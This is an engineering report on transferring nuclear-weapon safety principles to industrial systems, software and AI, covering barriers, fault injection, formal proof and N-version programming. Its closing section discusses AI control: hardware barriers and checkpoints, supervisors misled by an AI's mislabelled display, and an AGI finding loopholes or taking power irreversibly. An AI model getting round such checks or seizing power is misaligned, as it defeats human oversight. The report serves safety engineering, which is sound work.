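Passive devices can sometimes protect a system while it is running. In Control Global's *Exploit inherent safety first*, the engineer Andy Cannizzaro compares two ways of shutting off gas when a pipe breaks inside a building. One uses gas sensors that trigger an automatic valve. Dust can block the sensors, their calibration can drift, and the circuit board, power supply or valve can fail. The other is an excess-flow valve, which closes when the rush of gas through a broken pipe creates a large enough pressure difference across it. This valve has far fewer ways to fail, and engineers can test it more easily. Cannizzaro's claim that only one thing can go wrong with it is too generous, though, because a slow leak would not trip it and somebody could install the wrong size.

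### Reducing a hazard before controlling it

The chemical industry has a related approach called inherent safety, which the British engineer Trevor Kletz made famous. Control Global quotes his summary: "whatever you don't have, can't leak." The approach has four strategies:

- **Minimise:** keep less of the dangerous material.
- **Substitute:** use a safer material or process.
- **Moderate:** use the material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions.
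- **Simplify:** remove complications that give equipment and people more ways to fail.

Cannizzaro's example of substitution comes from the Second World War. A bullet glancing off an American tank could ignite leaking petrol, while the German tanks in his account ran on diesel, which gives off too little vapour at ordinary temperatures to form an explosive mixture. Thicker armour could not make up for this difference in fuel.

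Inherent safety reduces a hazard, whereas the 3I principles control one that has to remain. Weapon designers cannot remove a weapon's explosive power without defeating its purpose, although they can replace conventional explosive with insensitive explosive. The owner of a chemical plant has more options. A smaller reactor would release less if it burst, a different chemical route might produce less heat, and diluting the chemicals would slow the reaction. If the plant still needs a reaction that could run away, the catalyst support can protect against the danger.

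Engineers can use the two approaches together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Engineered Safety* (2015) describes an experiment that needed less than one volt but used a power supply capable of 200. A fault or a mistake could have put the full voltage on exposed metal probes. Sandia first isolated the experiment in an insulating box. It also planned to buy a power supply limited to less than 50 volts, which would reduce the danger even if somebody opened the box.

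Reducing one hazard can increase another. A plant that stores less acid may need more deliveries, and each delivery gives a worker another chance to connect the wrong container. Engineers therefore have to compare the whole operation before and after a change.

### Six conditions for transfer

The weapon, the reactor and the furnace suggest six conditions that a system should meet for the 3I principles to protect it. The list is original to this report, and Sandia has not published it.

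| Condition | Why it matters | Which principles need it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can name the catastrophic function | They have to know what to prevent and what energy or material could cause it | All three |
| Few paths lead to it | A barrier has to cover every path | Mainly isolation |
| The system has a passive safe state | Blocking or disabling the system must not cause a disaster | All three, but inoperability needs a permanent safe state |
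| Intended use is rare and distinct | The system has to distinguish a real command from an accident | Incompatibility needs distinct use; rare use helps isolation |
| Parts fail predictably | A barrier has to outlast the part designed to fail | All three, especially inoperability |
| Safeguards can be independent | One event must not defeat them all | None by itself, but any claim that multiplies failure probabilities |

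Incompatibility can work in a system that people use every day if an accident is unlikely to produce the same signal as the command. Inoperability is the most demanding principle because it destroys something the system needs. It suits the chemical reactor only if the owner can accept a ruined batch.

A system also does not need all three principles. In the United States, packages that carry large quantities of radioactive material must survive a series of tests, including impact and fire. Brown and Takahashi report that engineers arrange the tests to make the combined damage as severe as possible, and that the package must not leak afterwards. The package's safety depends mainly on isolation. Nobody needs to operate the contents during the journey, so there is no command that an accident could reproduce. There is usually no function to disable either, since the material is radioactive whatever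 happens to the package.

### Acid in the wrong pipe

An accident at Sandia provides a small industrial test of the six conditions. Workers mistakenly connected a 275-gallon (about 1,040-litre) container of sulphuric acid to a system that dispensed sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali. When they opened the valve, acid ran into pipes that still contained alkali, and the two reacted. The operator noticed immediately, closed the valve and disconnected the hose. About half a litre of acid poured into the spill containment, where it reacted with water. The resulting vapour set off a smoke detector, but nobody was hurt.

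Sandia began a trial of hose couplings that prevent an acid container from connecting to an alkali pipe. The couplings apply the incompatibility principle through shape instead of a signal. The system meets most of the conditions well. Engineers can name the dangerous event, acid meeting alkali, and the hose connection is the main path to it. An unconnected container is safe without power or supervision. Deliveries are frequent, but the coupling can allow correct connections and block wrong ones every time.

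The coupling still depends on people. If the supplier fills a container with the wrong chemical or fits the wrong coupling, the parts will still connect. A worker could also use an adapter to join parts that don't match. These mistakes are separate from picking up the wrong hose, so the coupling should make an accident less likely, but a second safeguard is still useful. The spill containment only partly worked as a second safeguard because the water in it reacted with the acid.

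Sandia National Laboratories prefers physical safeguards like this to procedures, which it expects to fail eventually because people make mistakes. It gives procedures no credit in nuclear weapon safety and wants at least one engineered safeguard, preferably two, in other hazardous work. Citing research by the quality engineer Joseph Juran in the 1920s and 1930s, Sandia also claims in its guidance that a second inspector usually adds almost nothing and that three can be less effective than one. This probably isn't true of every kind of check, but a coupling that does not fit has a clear advantage over an inspector who has to notice the wrong label.

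### Systems that have to keep working

For many machines, the hardest condition to meet is a passive safe state. A nuclear power reactor meets it only in part. Control Global explains that in American reactors, the water that cools the fuel also helps sustain the chain reaction. If the water overheats and expands or boils, the chain reaction slows by itself. But the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the reactor still needs cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the operating reactors shut down after an earthquake, but three later melted down because a tsunami had cut power to their cooling systems.

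The principles suit an airliner in flight even less. Its pilots cannot make it safe by switching everything off, because it needs lift and control until it has landed. It can glide without engines, but only for a limited time, and it needs somewhere to land. Brewer points out that a weapon is unpowered for most of its life and works only once. An airliner takes off, flies and lands many times. Airliners therefore need more active safety features, including their engines.

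| Condition | Airliner in flight | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic function can be named | Partly: many disasters come from losing a function | Partly, for the same reason |
| Few paths lead to it | No | No |
| Passive safe state | No | No, if the patient cannot breathe unaided |
| Intended use is rare and distinct | No | No |
| Parts fail predictably | Some do | Some do |
| Safeguards can be independent | Partly | Partly |

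Independence is still valuable when the other conditions aren't met. Brewer gives the example of moving an aircraft's control surfaces with both hydraulic and electric systems. Each system has to keep the controls working when the other fails, whereas a weapon's barriers only have to block something.

The 3I principles can also protect a single function of an aircraft, such as the thrust reverser. It directs engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, and it must not open in flight. Engineers can identify this danger, the reverser has a safe closed position, and its intended use on the runway is distinct from flight. Locks that stay closed without power can isolate it, and its controls can require signals that are unlikely to occur together in the air. If a lock jams on landing, the pilots can usually rely on the wheel brakes and a longer stretch of runway, so a jammed lock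 is much less serious than a reverser that opens at altitude.

A medical ventilator shows why engineers have to look at each function separately. If it stops, a patient who depends on it can die within minutes. A part that permanently disabled the ventilator when it overheated might prevent a fire but kill the patient. The ventilator instead needs backup power, alarms and staff who can quickly provide air by hand.

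Suppose that a permanent cut-out prevents one death in every 100,000 days of use but is triggered by mistake ten times in the same period. If in one in five of these cases staff cannot restore the air supply in time, the cut-out causes two deaths for each one it prevents. The same rate of mistakes might be acceptable in a chemical plant, where each one ruins a batch.

Excessive air pressure can also injure the patient's lungs. A spring-loaded valve can release the excess without power or a signal from the controller. The valve must then close so the ventilator can deliver the next breath.

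## Whether the principles work in software

Computers now control many machines that can kill people, including airliners, ventilators and industrial furnaces. Engineers trust a strong link in a nuclear weapon partly because they know how steel behaves in a fire. Software has no comparable physical properties, and it can send a disastrous command even when its hardware is working perfectly.

### Leveson's argument

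In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), the MIT safety engineer Leveson argues that the methods that kept nuclear weapons safe will not be enough for systems that depend on software.

She calls the 3I approach "brilliant", but thinks it succeeded because designers implemented it with simple mechanical devices and kept software out of them. Her examples are poor evidence for this, because the bombs at Palomares and Thule predated the 3I principles. The premise is still reasonable, because engineers can predict how a simple mechanism will behave.

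Her second premise is that accidents in complex systems often happen without anything failing. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, which was normal for this equipment. The software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, but the designers had not considered every way the two would interact.

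Leveson concludes that reliable components do not make a safe system. Engineers can find a machine's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, because a part weighs the same inside the machine as outside it. They can't work out its safety this way when the parts affect one another. She also thinks software can be written with few errors. The Space Shuttle's flight software had very few, which she attributes to strict requirements, disciplined work and close oversight by NASA. But fewer coding errors would not have saved the lander, because its software did what its specification required.

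Weapon engineers would probably accept most of this. The problem at Goldsboro arose because the bomb's sensors correctly detected that it was falling. The 3I principles don't depend on every component working, and a barrier can stop a dangerous command whether it comes from a burned circuit or from a program that works as specified.

Another of Leveson's examples shows how a barrier might help. A Navy pilot, following instructions for a test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if something was in the way, and an antenna was blocking the dummy, so it fired a live one. If the live missiles had needed a separate signal that the test never sent, the software could have selected the same missile without launching it.

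The lander is a harder case because it had no passive safe state. Its engines had to run until touchdown and then stop promptly. A barrier that simply blocked the shutdown command would have prevented an early shutdown, but it would also have created a new danger by leaving the engines running after touchdown.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which people and computers send commands and receive information about the results. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous and look for ways the system could send it at those times.

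In many of these, the controller's model of the system is wrong. The lander's software recorded that the craft had landed while it was still in the air, and the shutdown command followed logically from that record.

In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its new defence system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Leveson illustrates the findings with a fictional version of the system. Its fire control computer can send a "Fire Enable" command, which lets a launch station accept launch instructions. The computer should send this command only if an operator has entered "Weapons Free" and the system has at least one active track, meaning a radar record of a possible target.

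The software could mark a track as inactive after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact or after a confirmed interception. Operators chose which of these rules to apply, and nobody had properly considered that switching off all three would leave old tracks active indefinitely. An operator who then entered "Weapons Free" by mistake would immediately enable the launch station, even with nothing in the sky to shoot at. This would remove one of the obstacles to launching an interceptor, though it would not launch one by itself.

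A fault tree that listed only component failures would not have included this, because every component was working. But STPA depends on analysts thinking of the right scenarios, and Leveson, who developed it, gives few figures to support her claim that it outperforms older methods.

STPA and the 3I principles serve different purposes. STPA can identify "Fire Enable" as a dangerous command and show how it might arise. Engineers then have to prevent it, and Leveson lists interlocks and barriers as ways to do so.

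### Operations that must happen at most once

Sandia engineers have tried to apply the weapon principles to small computers built into other equipment. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) starts with a narrow class of actions, called "at-most-once, requiring authorization" operations. The system must be able to perform the action, but only with a person's consent and at most once per authorisation. Examples include opening the outer door of a space station's airlock and releasing the safety restraint on a roller coaster.

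These operations fit the six conditions for transfer unusually well, mainly because doing nothing is safe. This also rules out automatic retries, which are common in software. If a shop's computer charges a card but the confirmation gets lost, retrying charges the customer again. Williams wants the system to stop and ask for fresh authorisation.

Williams addresses physical faults that change what the processor does. A program is a list of instructions at numbered addresses. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit in the address of the next instruction, and the processor may then jump to the instruction that opens the airlock, skipping every check before it. A flipped bit can also reverse the result of a check. Adding more checks in a row does not solve this, because the fault may occur after the last one.

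Command interleaving therefore makes the hardware unable to act until three messages have arrived from outside, from at least two independent sources:

1. A person authorises the operation. The software then makes the hardware ready to accept settings, for instance by switching on its power.
2. Sensors confirm that conditions are right. For the airlock, the inner door must be closed and the pressure must be equal on both sides of the outer door. The software then configures the hardware, ideally with data from the messages received so far.
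3. A final command arrives. The software checks that it has received all three messages and passes on the codes that the hardware needs.

If the processor jumps to the last instruction too early, the hardware has no settings and the codes are not in the computer. A short circuit might supply the power, but it would not supply either of these.

Williams also recommends leaving each input disabled until the system needs it. In a simple model, a false signal can enter at either of two points, and any given bit flips with probability *P*. If the input is enabled from the start, the chance of a false signal is about 2*P*. If it is disabled, a fault must also flip the bit that enables it, so the chance falls to

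*P* × 2*P* = 2*P*^2.

With *P* at one in 1,000, this reduces the risk from about two in 1,000 to two in a million. But the calculation assumes that the two bits flip independently, and they sit on the same chip, where a lightning strike could easily affect both.

Williams goes through the possible states of the hardware and software and concludes that no two independent faults could trigger the operation. The argument is logical and wasn't tested on real equipment, and it doesn't cover three faults or a cyberattack. Protection also weakens once the authorisation has arrived, because an accident then needs to reproduce fewer steps.

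### Keeping the output pattern out of the computer

McGovney and Jensen's *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems* describes an earlier Sandia design that takes the same idea further. The software can operate an external device only by sending the right pattern of bits, which neither of the system's two processors holds in usable form.

Each processor stores a scrambled version of the pattern instead of the real one. To recover the real pattern, it needs a key that it calculates from the operator's password and a phrase of its own. The system does not store the password. The scrambling rule, called "exclusive or", compares the bits of the pattern and the key and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same key again restores the original.

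An invented example with four bits shows the effect:

| | Processor A | Processor B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern the device needs | 0001 | 0001 |
| Key from the correct password | 0110 | 1011 |
| Scrambled pattern in memory | 0111 | 1010 |
| Result of applying the key again | 0001 | 0001 |

A separate circuit, the comparator, passes on the output only if both processors send identical bits. If a fault makes the software send its stored data without a password, the comparator receives 0111 from one processor and 1010 from the other. It then clears the output and locks until somebody resets the system.

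With a wrong password, each processor produces an effectively random pattern. The chance that two random patterns match is 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and about 1 in 4 billion for 32 bits. Even if they match, the device still needs the correct pattern. These odds are calculated and assume that the comparator works.

McGovney and Jensen assume that the software always fails, so they do not need to estimate how often it does. Sandia's 1972 weapon concept was based on a similar assumption about everything outside the exclusion region. In both cases, safety depends on a small piece of hardware that engineers can analyse and test.

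The lock is less permanent than a strong link's, because a reset allows another attempt. If a fault restarted the system once a second and supplied new random data each time, two 16-bit outputs would match after about 18 hours on average. With 32-bit outputs, a match would take about 136 years on average.

The design also cannot protect anything beyond the comparator. In McGovney and Jensen's simplest example, the device responds when a single wire switches from off to on, and a short circuit in that wire could also trigger it. The method works with longer signals too, but the device must respond only to a longer signal, as a strong link does.

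### What faults do to an unprotected processor

Sandia has measured how an ordinary processor behaves when parts of it fail. In *Fault testing a synthesizable embedded processor at gate level using FPGA emulation*, Mannos and Dziki used a reproduction of a small processor called the LEON3 to run a program that encrypted a short message and checked the result against the correct answer. They tested faults at each of the processor's 15,384 logic inputs, one at a time. In separate runs, they held the input at 0, held it at 1, delayed it by one clock cycle and reversed it. Testing every fault with two sets of data took about 123,000 runs.

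The output was normal in 42 per cent of the runs and missing, incomplete or corrupt in another 54 per cent. In the most worrying cases, which were much rarer, the program reported a wrong result as correct (roughly 0.2 per cent of runs) or revealed parts of the secret key or the original message (79 runs).

Every run included a deliberate fault, so these percentages are not accident rates. They do show that a program's check on its own work can fail along with the work. About one fault in 500 did this, far too many for a system that relies on the check to prevent a disaster. The jumps that Williams worries about also seem realistic. In 430 runs, the processor skipped up to 7,630 memory accesses and still produced the right output, so a correct result does not prove the program followed the correct path.

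Mannos, Plusquellic and Dziki repeated the experiment on a larger processor in *Information Leakage Analysis of a RISC-V Microprocessor using Accelerated Fault Injection* (2020), with more than 6.8 million tests and up to five faults at once. The share of runs with entirely normal output fell from 76 per cent with one fault to 62 per cent with five. On one slide they call the RISC-V processor more prone to leaking data than the LEON3, and on another they call it less prone. Each chip had about 400 leak-prone inputs, but the RISC-V chip had more than five times as many inputs in total, so a random fault was less likely to cause a leak in it.

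Neither processor was protected against faults, so the experiments support the case for designs like command interleaving but do not show how well such designs work.

### Where the likeness fails

Each of the 3I principles has a counterpart in a computer, but some are much closer than others.

| Principle | Counterpart in a computer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate processors or memory, and hardware that has no power until needed | Separate parts may still share a power supply, a data link or a design error |
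| Incompatibility | A complex authorisation message containing data the hardware needs | Computers easily store, copy and resend messages |
| Inoperability | An erased key or a blown electronic fuse | Either may need a working circuit at the time of the accident, and a key may have copies |

Incompatibility transfers best to software because a unique signal is already information. The rule against storing the signal applies to computers as well as weapons, but it is harder to follow in a computer because ordinary software keeps temporary copies of almost everything it handles.

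Isolation transfers to software if it is physical. Two programs on one processor may have separate areas of memory, but the separation depends on circuits in that processor, which a fault can also damage. A processor that has no connection to the dangerous hardware is easier to trust. As another barrier, Williams suggests keeping the most dangerous instructions out of working memory until the sensors have confirmed that conditions are right, so that the processor cannot jump to them before then.

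Inoperability is the principle that transfers least well to software. Unlike a weapon's capacitor, a program has no temperature at which it reliably stops working. The chip running it eventually fails in a fire, but the fault experiments suggest that it may do many other things first.

Engineers can encrypt a critical program and erase the only copy of the key if something goes wrong, which makes the program permanently useless. But this isn't passive safety, because the computer has to detect the accident, trigger the erasure and have enough power to complete it. Storing the key in memory that loses its contents without power comes closer to passive safety, but it protects only against accidents that cut the power. Blowing an electronic fuse makes a lasting physical change, but something still has to send the current.

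Erasing a key can also be dangerous. Williams lists destroying a key in a crashed police drone as an operation that needs authorisation, because doing it too early would cause an irreversible loss. A system that erases keys as a safeguard would therefore also need safeguards against erasing them too early.

Good software practice also works against permanent failure. Operators keep backups so they can restore a damaged system quickly, and a restored copy is as capable as the original.

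The practical solution is often to put the weak link in the machine that the software controls. The catalyst support in Sandia's chemical reactor would still decompose in a runaway reaction if the control program had crashed or was sending wrong commands. This fits Leveson's advice to use less software wherever hardware is easier to trust.

### Proving that something never happens

None of these designs removes mistakes in the program. *A Domain-Specific Language for High-Consequence Control Software* (Armstrong and Hulette, 2019) explains that programmers concentrate on what a system should do because tests can easily confirm it. It is harder to check that the system never does what it must not, since each test covers only one sequence of events. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every sequence that a model of the system allows.

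Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Q*, demonstrate Sandia's method on a coffee maker. The machine waits for a coin, waits for the customer to confirm the order, and then brews for two ticks of a clock. One of its "never" properties is that the machine must not return to waiting for confirmation once the coffee is ready. Software called a model checker examines all the states the machine can reach. If any state violates the property, the checker lists the steps that led there, and engineers can turn those steps into a test.

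The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of connected units. Five units with 100 states each can have 100^5, or ten billion, combined states. Even small Sandia models have sometimes produced files of many gigabytes.

Refinement makes the problem more manageable. Engineers first prove the property for a simple model and then add detail in stages. At each stage they prove that the new model does nothing the previous one ruled out. Suppose the simple model of an airlock has only two doors and a rule that one must be closed before the other opens. Engineers prove that both doors are never open together. They then add motors, sensors and a timer, and prove that every step of the detailed model either matches a step the simple model allowed or leaves both doors as they were. It follows that the detailed model never has both doors open together either, so engineers don't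 have to repeat the original proof.

In the last stage, Sandia's tools turn the model into a contract for each part of the code, which states what must be true before and after that part runs. Other tools then try to prove that the code fulfils every contract.

A "never" proof covers only half of the always/never rule, since an airlock that never opened either door would pass it. Pollard and colleagues therefore give the coffee maker a second property, that it can eventually serve coffee after somebody has paid. Refinement preserves the "never" properties automatically, but engineers may have to prove again that the detailed system still works.

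Armstrong et al., in *Verifying simple, yet high-consequence controls*, compare most of Sandia's control systems to a dishwasher because they are simple enough to analyse but have many strict safety requirements. Their simplicity limits how far the method's success extends. Leveson notes that a modern car contains over 100 million lines of software, and a proof about its braking controller would establish little about the rest.

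### What a proof assumes

A proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down. *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* (Mayo, 2017) makes this point about formal methods in general, and Pollard and colleagues acknowledge that engineers write the properties by hand. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification, so a proof that it did would have succeeded. To catch the error, someone would have had to require that the engines never shut down in flight and include the false leg signals in the model.

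The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes. Sandia's tools accept without proof the descriptions of how the code communicates with sensors and other devices, and a fire could make those descriptions false.

*Leveraging abstraction to establish out-of-nominal safety properties*, by Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette, offers a partial solution, illustrated with a turnstile controller. They allow the model of a system to behave in ways that represent damage, then try to prove that the most important safety requirements still hold. For example, if engineers can prove that an airlock stays safe whatever one of its sensors reports, they do not need to predict what that sensor will report after it burns.

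However, the proof covers only the kinds of damage that the model includes. If the model includes wrong sensor readings but no new connections between circuits, the proof does not cover a charred board that joins the sensor's wire to the door motor. Mayo therefore wants engineers to study the physics of the damage and confirm that the model represents it.

Some designs also tolerate errors better than others. Mayo simulated networks of 20 simple logic elements that added two one-bit numbers, and introduced random errors. The errors tended to die out when each element took input from fewer than two others on average, and to spread when the average was above two. Mayo then exhaustively checked how a single error affected a 20-step calculation in one network of each kind. An error at any step could spoil the answer in the more connected network, while only an error in the last five steps could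 do so in the less connected one. These networks are tiny, but the result supports the general preference for simple safety-critical parts.

### Why testing cannot supply the missing evidence

Testing is not a practical substitute for proving that life-critical software is safe, because it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for life-critical systems. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed.

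| Copies under test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Programs do not wear out, and Leveson objects to giving them a failure rate because software errors are not random events. Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect, but point out that its inputs vary unpredictably, so an error that only a rare input can reveal will appear at unpredictable times.

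Fixing errors as they turn up doesn't help enough either, because each remaining error tends to be harder to find than the one before. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six experimental programs to estimate how long it would take to find the last error that mattered. Even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use, the estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years.

They quote the statistician Bev Littlewood, who wrote that even if a program were this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini developed the argument further in 1993. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. If engineers start with no information about a program's failure rate and it then runs for *t* hours without failing, a standard statistical estimate of its chance of surviving another *s* hours is

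*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For its chance of failing in the next ten hours to be as low as one in a billion, it would need to have run for about ten billion hours without a failure.

Testing can support more modest claims, such as that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That might be enough if an independent physical safeguard also had to fail before anyone was hurt.

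### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have also tried to get independence from software alone. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli illustrate the appeal with a system that runs three versions once a second, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance of system failure in that hour could be as high as one in 100.

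*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

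Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. In some cases, eight versions failed on the same input.

Eight of the 27 versions would be very unlikely to fail on the same input by chance. Every version was correct in more than 99 per cent of cases. Even if each failed independently in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of exactly eight failing on a given input would be about 2 in 10 billion, and the chance of that happening at least once in a million cases would be about 1 in 5,000.

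The programmers worked separately but still made similar mistakes, probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had caused the most difficulty, their answers were surprisingly similar.

The programmers in the experiment were students who all solved the same problem, and a version failed a test if any of 241 results was wrong, even if its decision about launching was right. The results therefore cannot predict how often professional teams would make the same mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming also criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The results do show that engineers cannot assume versions will fail independently just because separate teams wrote them. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method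 needs care.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) attributes renewed interest in the method to language models, which have made extra versions cheap. Cost used to be a serious obstacle, but reducing it does not make the versions' mistakes more independent. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than versions from different people.

Multiple versions are more useful when a disagreement can trigger a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The system did not need to work out which program was right, so a mistake in one could only delay a train. Two identical mistakes could still send a train the wrong way. McGovney and Jensen's comparator partly addresses this problem by giving its two processors different data, so that the same fault in both is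 likely to produce different outputs. This protects against a fault that releases the output without authorisation, but if the specification contains the wrong output pattern, both processors will reproduce it and the comparator will let it through.

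## Whether the principles work for autonomous systems and AI

People may want to apply nuclear weapon safety principles to AI for either of two purposes. One is to prevent an AI system from performing a specific dangerous action alone, such as firing a weapon or starting a powerful machine. The other is to make a general AI system safe in all its uses. Engineers already know how to do much of the first, and it requires little knowledge of the AI. The second is far harder because the danger is not limited to one action that engineers can guard.

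### Guarding one action

An AI system might steer a demolition robot and choose where its hydraulic shears cut steel beams. The pump that drives the shears could have a separate power line, which stays disconnected until a supervisor turns a key at a panel the AI cannot operate. If the AI mistakenly sent a "cut" command before then, the shears would not move because the pump would have no power.

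The engineers can assume that the AI sends the worst possible command at the worst possible time, so they need to analyse only the key, the power line and the pump, without predicting what the AI will do. Sandia made the same worst-case assumption in 1972 about everything outside the exclusion region. The action also meets the six conditions for transfer fairly well. The dangerous function is easy to name, one power line leads to it, and cutting a beam is quite different from driving around a site. Idle shears are usually safe, though they may need a mechanical latch so that they do not drop a beam if the power fails.

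The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) applies similar reasoning to military drones and other unmanned vehicles. It covers anything that releases hazardous energy, including rocket motors, bomb racks and lasers, and rules out AI control of these systems. It recommends keeping the vehicle's power away from the firing circuits until somebody intends to fire. Otherwise, an electrical short could set off the weapon, or a defensive system could respond to a false radar image even if its software works as specified.

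Firing should also require at least two different messages in the right order. Each must come from a separate action by the controller, and they should not both originate in the vehicle. These rules closely resemble the nuclear safety principles of isolation, incompatibility and independence, but include no equivalent of a weak link.

Leveson uses a fictional missile defence system to show why the order of messages matters. Its fire control computer sends "Fire Enable" when it identifies a threat and, if the target turns out to be friendly, sends "Fire Disable" through a different channel. A delay in the first channel could make the commands arrive in the wrong order, leaving the launch station enabled. The Pentagon guide calls for vehicles that can determine the order in which the controller issued the arming and firing messages. It also suggests giving safety-significant commands an expiry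 time.

Machines that learn create a further problem, because anything a drone learns after engineers have tested its decision-making invalidates those tests. The guide therefore recommends that operators be able to switch learning off, and that new behaviour be kept away from safety functions until engineers have validated it. It also recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where a person or a simple, predictable program reviews what the AI plans to do and can block it. Engineers can verify such a program even if they cannot verify the AI.

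The guide has two weaknesses. Its precepts are recommendations, and a programme can depart from them if it documents its reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk. It also defines a "control entity", the source of the arming and firing messages, as either a human or authorised software, so software could send both messages under criteria an operator set in advance. The barrier would still stop a short circuit, but it would stop a mistaken attack only if the software sending the messages did not make the same mistake as the vehicle.

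### What the person with the key knows

A separate authorisation shows that a person wants the action, but the person may want it because of false information. Suppose one in 1,000 cuts the robot proposes is dangerous, and a supervisor who can see the beam mistakenly approves one in 50 of these. A dangerous cut then happens once in every 50,000 proposed cuts. If the supervisor sees only a screen on which the AI has labelled a gas pipe as a beam, the same error produces both the request and the approval. If the supervisor approves nine in ten such requests, a dangerous cut happens about once in every 1,100 proposed cuts, even though the key and the power line work correctly.

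The Pentagon guide partly covers this case by requiring that AI not affect the processing or display of safety-significant information. For the robot, that could mean a second camera that shows a plain, unlabeled picture. The camera does not help much if the supervisor has stopped looking. Requiring approval protects best when the action is rare, but a robot that makes 400 cuts a day produces 400 requests, nearly all of them harmless, and the supervisor can easily start approving them out of habit.

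The same problem is much more serious in nuclear command and control, the system that warns of attacks and carries the president's orders. Leveson notes that false alarms over 50 years have not caused a loss, and credits this mostly to conservative engineering. She would prohibit AI in these systems because nobody can adequately assure that it is trustworthy. She accepts that designers can no longer keep software out of critical functions altogether, but wants them to use as little as possible.

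Her objection is about evidence, so the great improvement in AI since she wrote in 2019 does not resolve it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but its designers would still have to show how it would behave in a war unlike any in its training data. In September 2026, OpenAI described a similar difficulty with its own models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe, as an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

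A complete ban may still be too broad. An AI that checks maintenance records is less dangerous than one that interprets radar data, particularly if people have time to check its results. But strong links don't protect against bad advice. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and the president believed it and ordered a launch, the order would be genuine, and the weapons would respond as designed.

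### A product without a specification

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he asks whether their methods would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued that AI safety should adopt the best practices of other engineering fields, including a specification hundreds of pages long.

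In those practices, as Byrnes describes them, the engineers know exactly what a device has to do and in what conditions. A sensor, for example, may have to deliver a measurement every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. The engineers also understand how the device works well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. Besides a pass or fail result, their tests produce large amounts of data to compare with the predictions, and a mismatch can reveal something the engineers had overlooked.

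An AGI that founded and ran a company would have no such specification. Byrnes points out that nobody in 1994 could have written instructions for Amazon's cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Much of the value of such an AI would come from doing things that nobody had thought of.

Byrnes still thinks engineers need this rigour. His colleagues also built an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, where it had to work the first time. AGI systems would face a similar test when they first had an opportunity to take power irreversibly, and nobody could rehearse that safely. He calls the established practices "the bare minimum" for such a situation, but admits he does not know how to apply them. He expects a specification would have to describe the AI's motivation or disposition instead of its individual actions.

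One reply to Byrnes's essay recommends specifying only the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that make them possible, as Leveson's STPA does. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, its designers should keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Byrnes had already considered giving an AI a list of prohibitions. He argued that an AI that followed only the letter of the list would find loopholes, while one that reliably followed its spirit would need only the rule "Don't do bad things." He thinks nobody understands how to build either kind of AI as well as high-reliability engineering requires.

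This objection is strong for rules that the AI itself has to interpret, but much weaker when something outside the AI can prevent the outcome. Barriers enforce the rule against accidental detonation, so a nuclear weapon does not have to interpret it. Engineers can likewise specify that the robot's shears must have no power without the key, but they cannot do the same for "don't break the law", because no single barrier separates legal actions from illegal ones.

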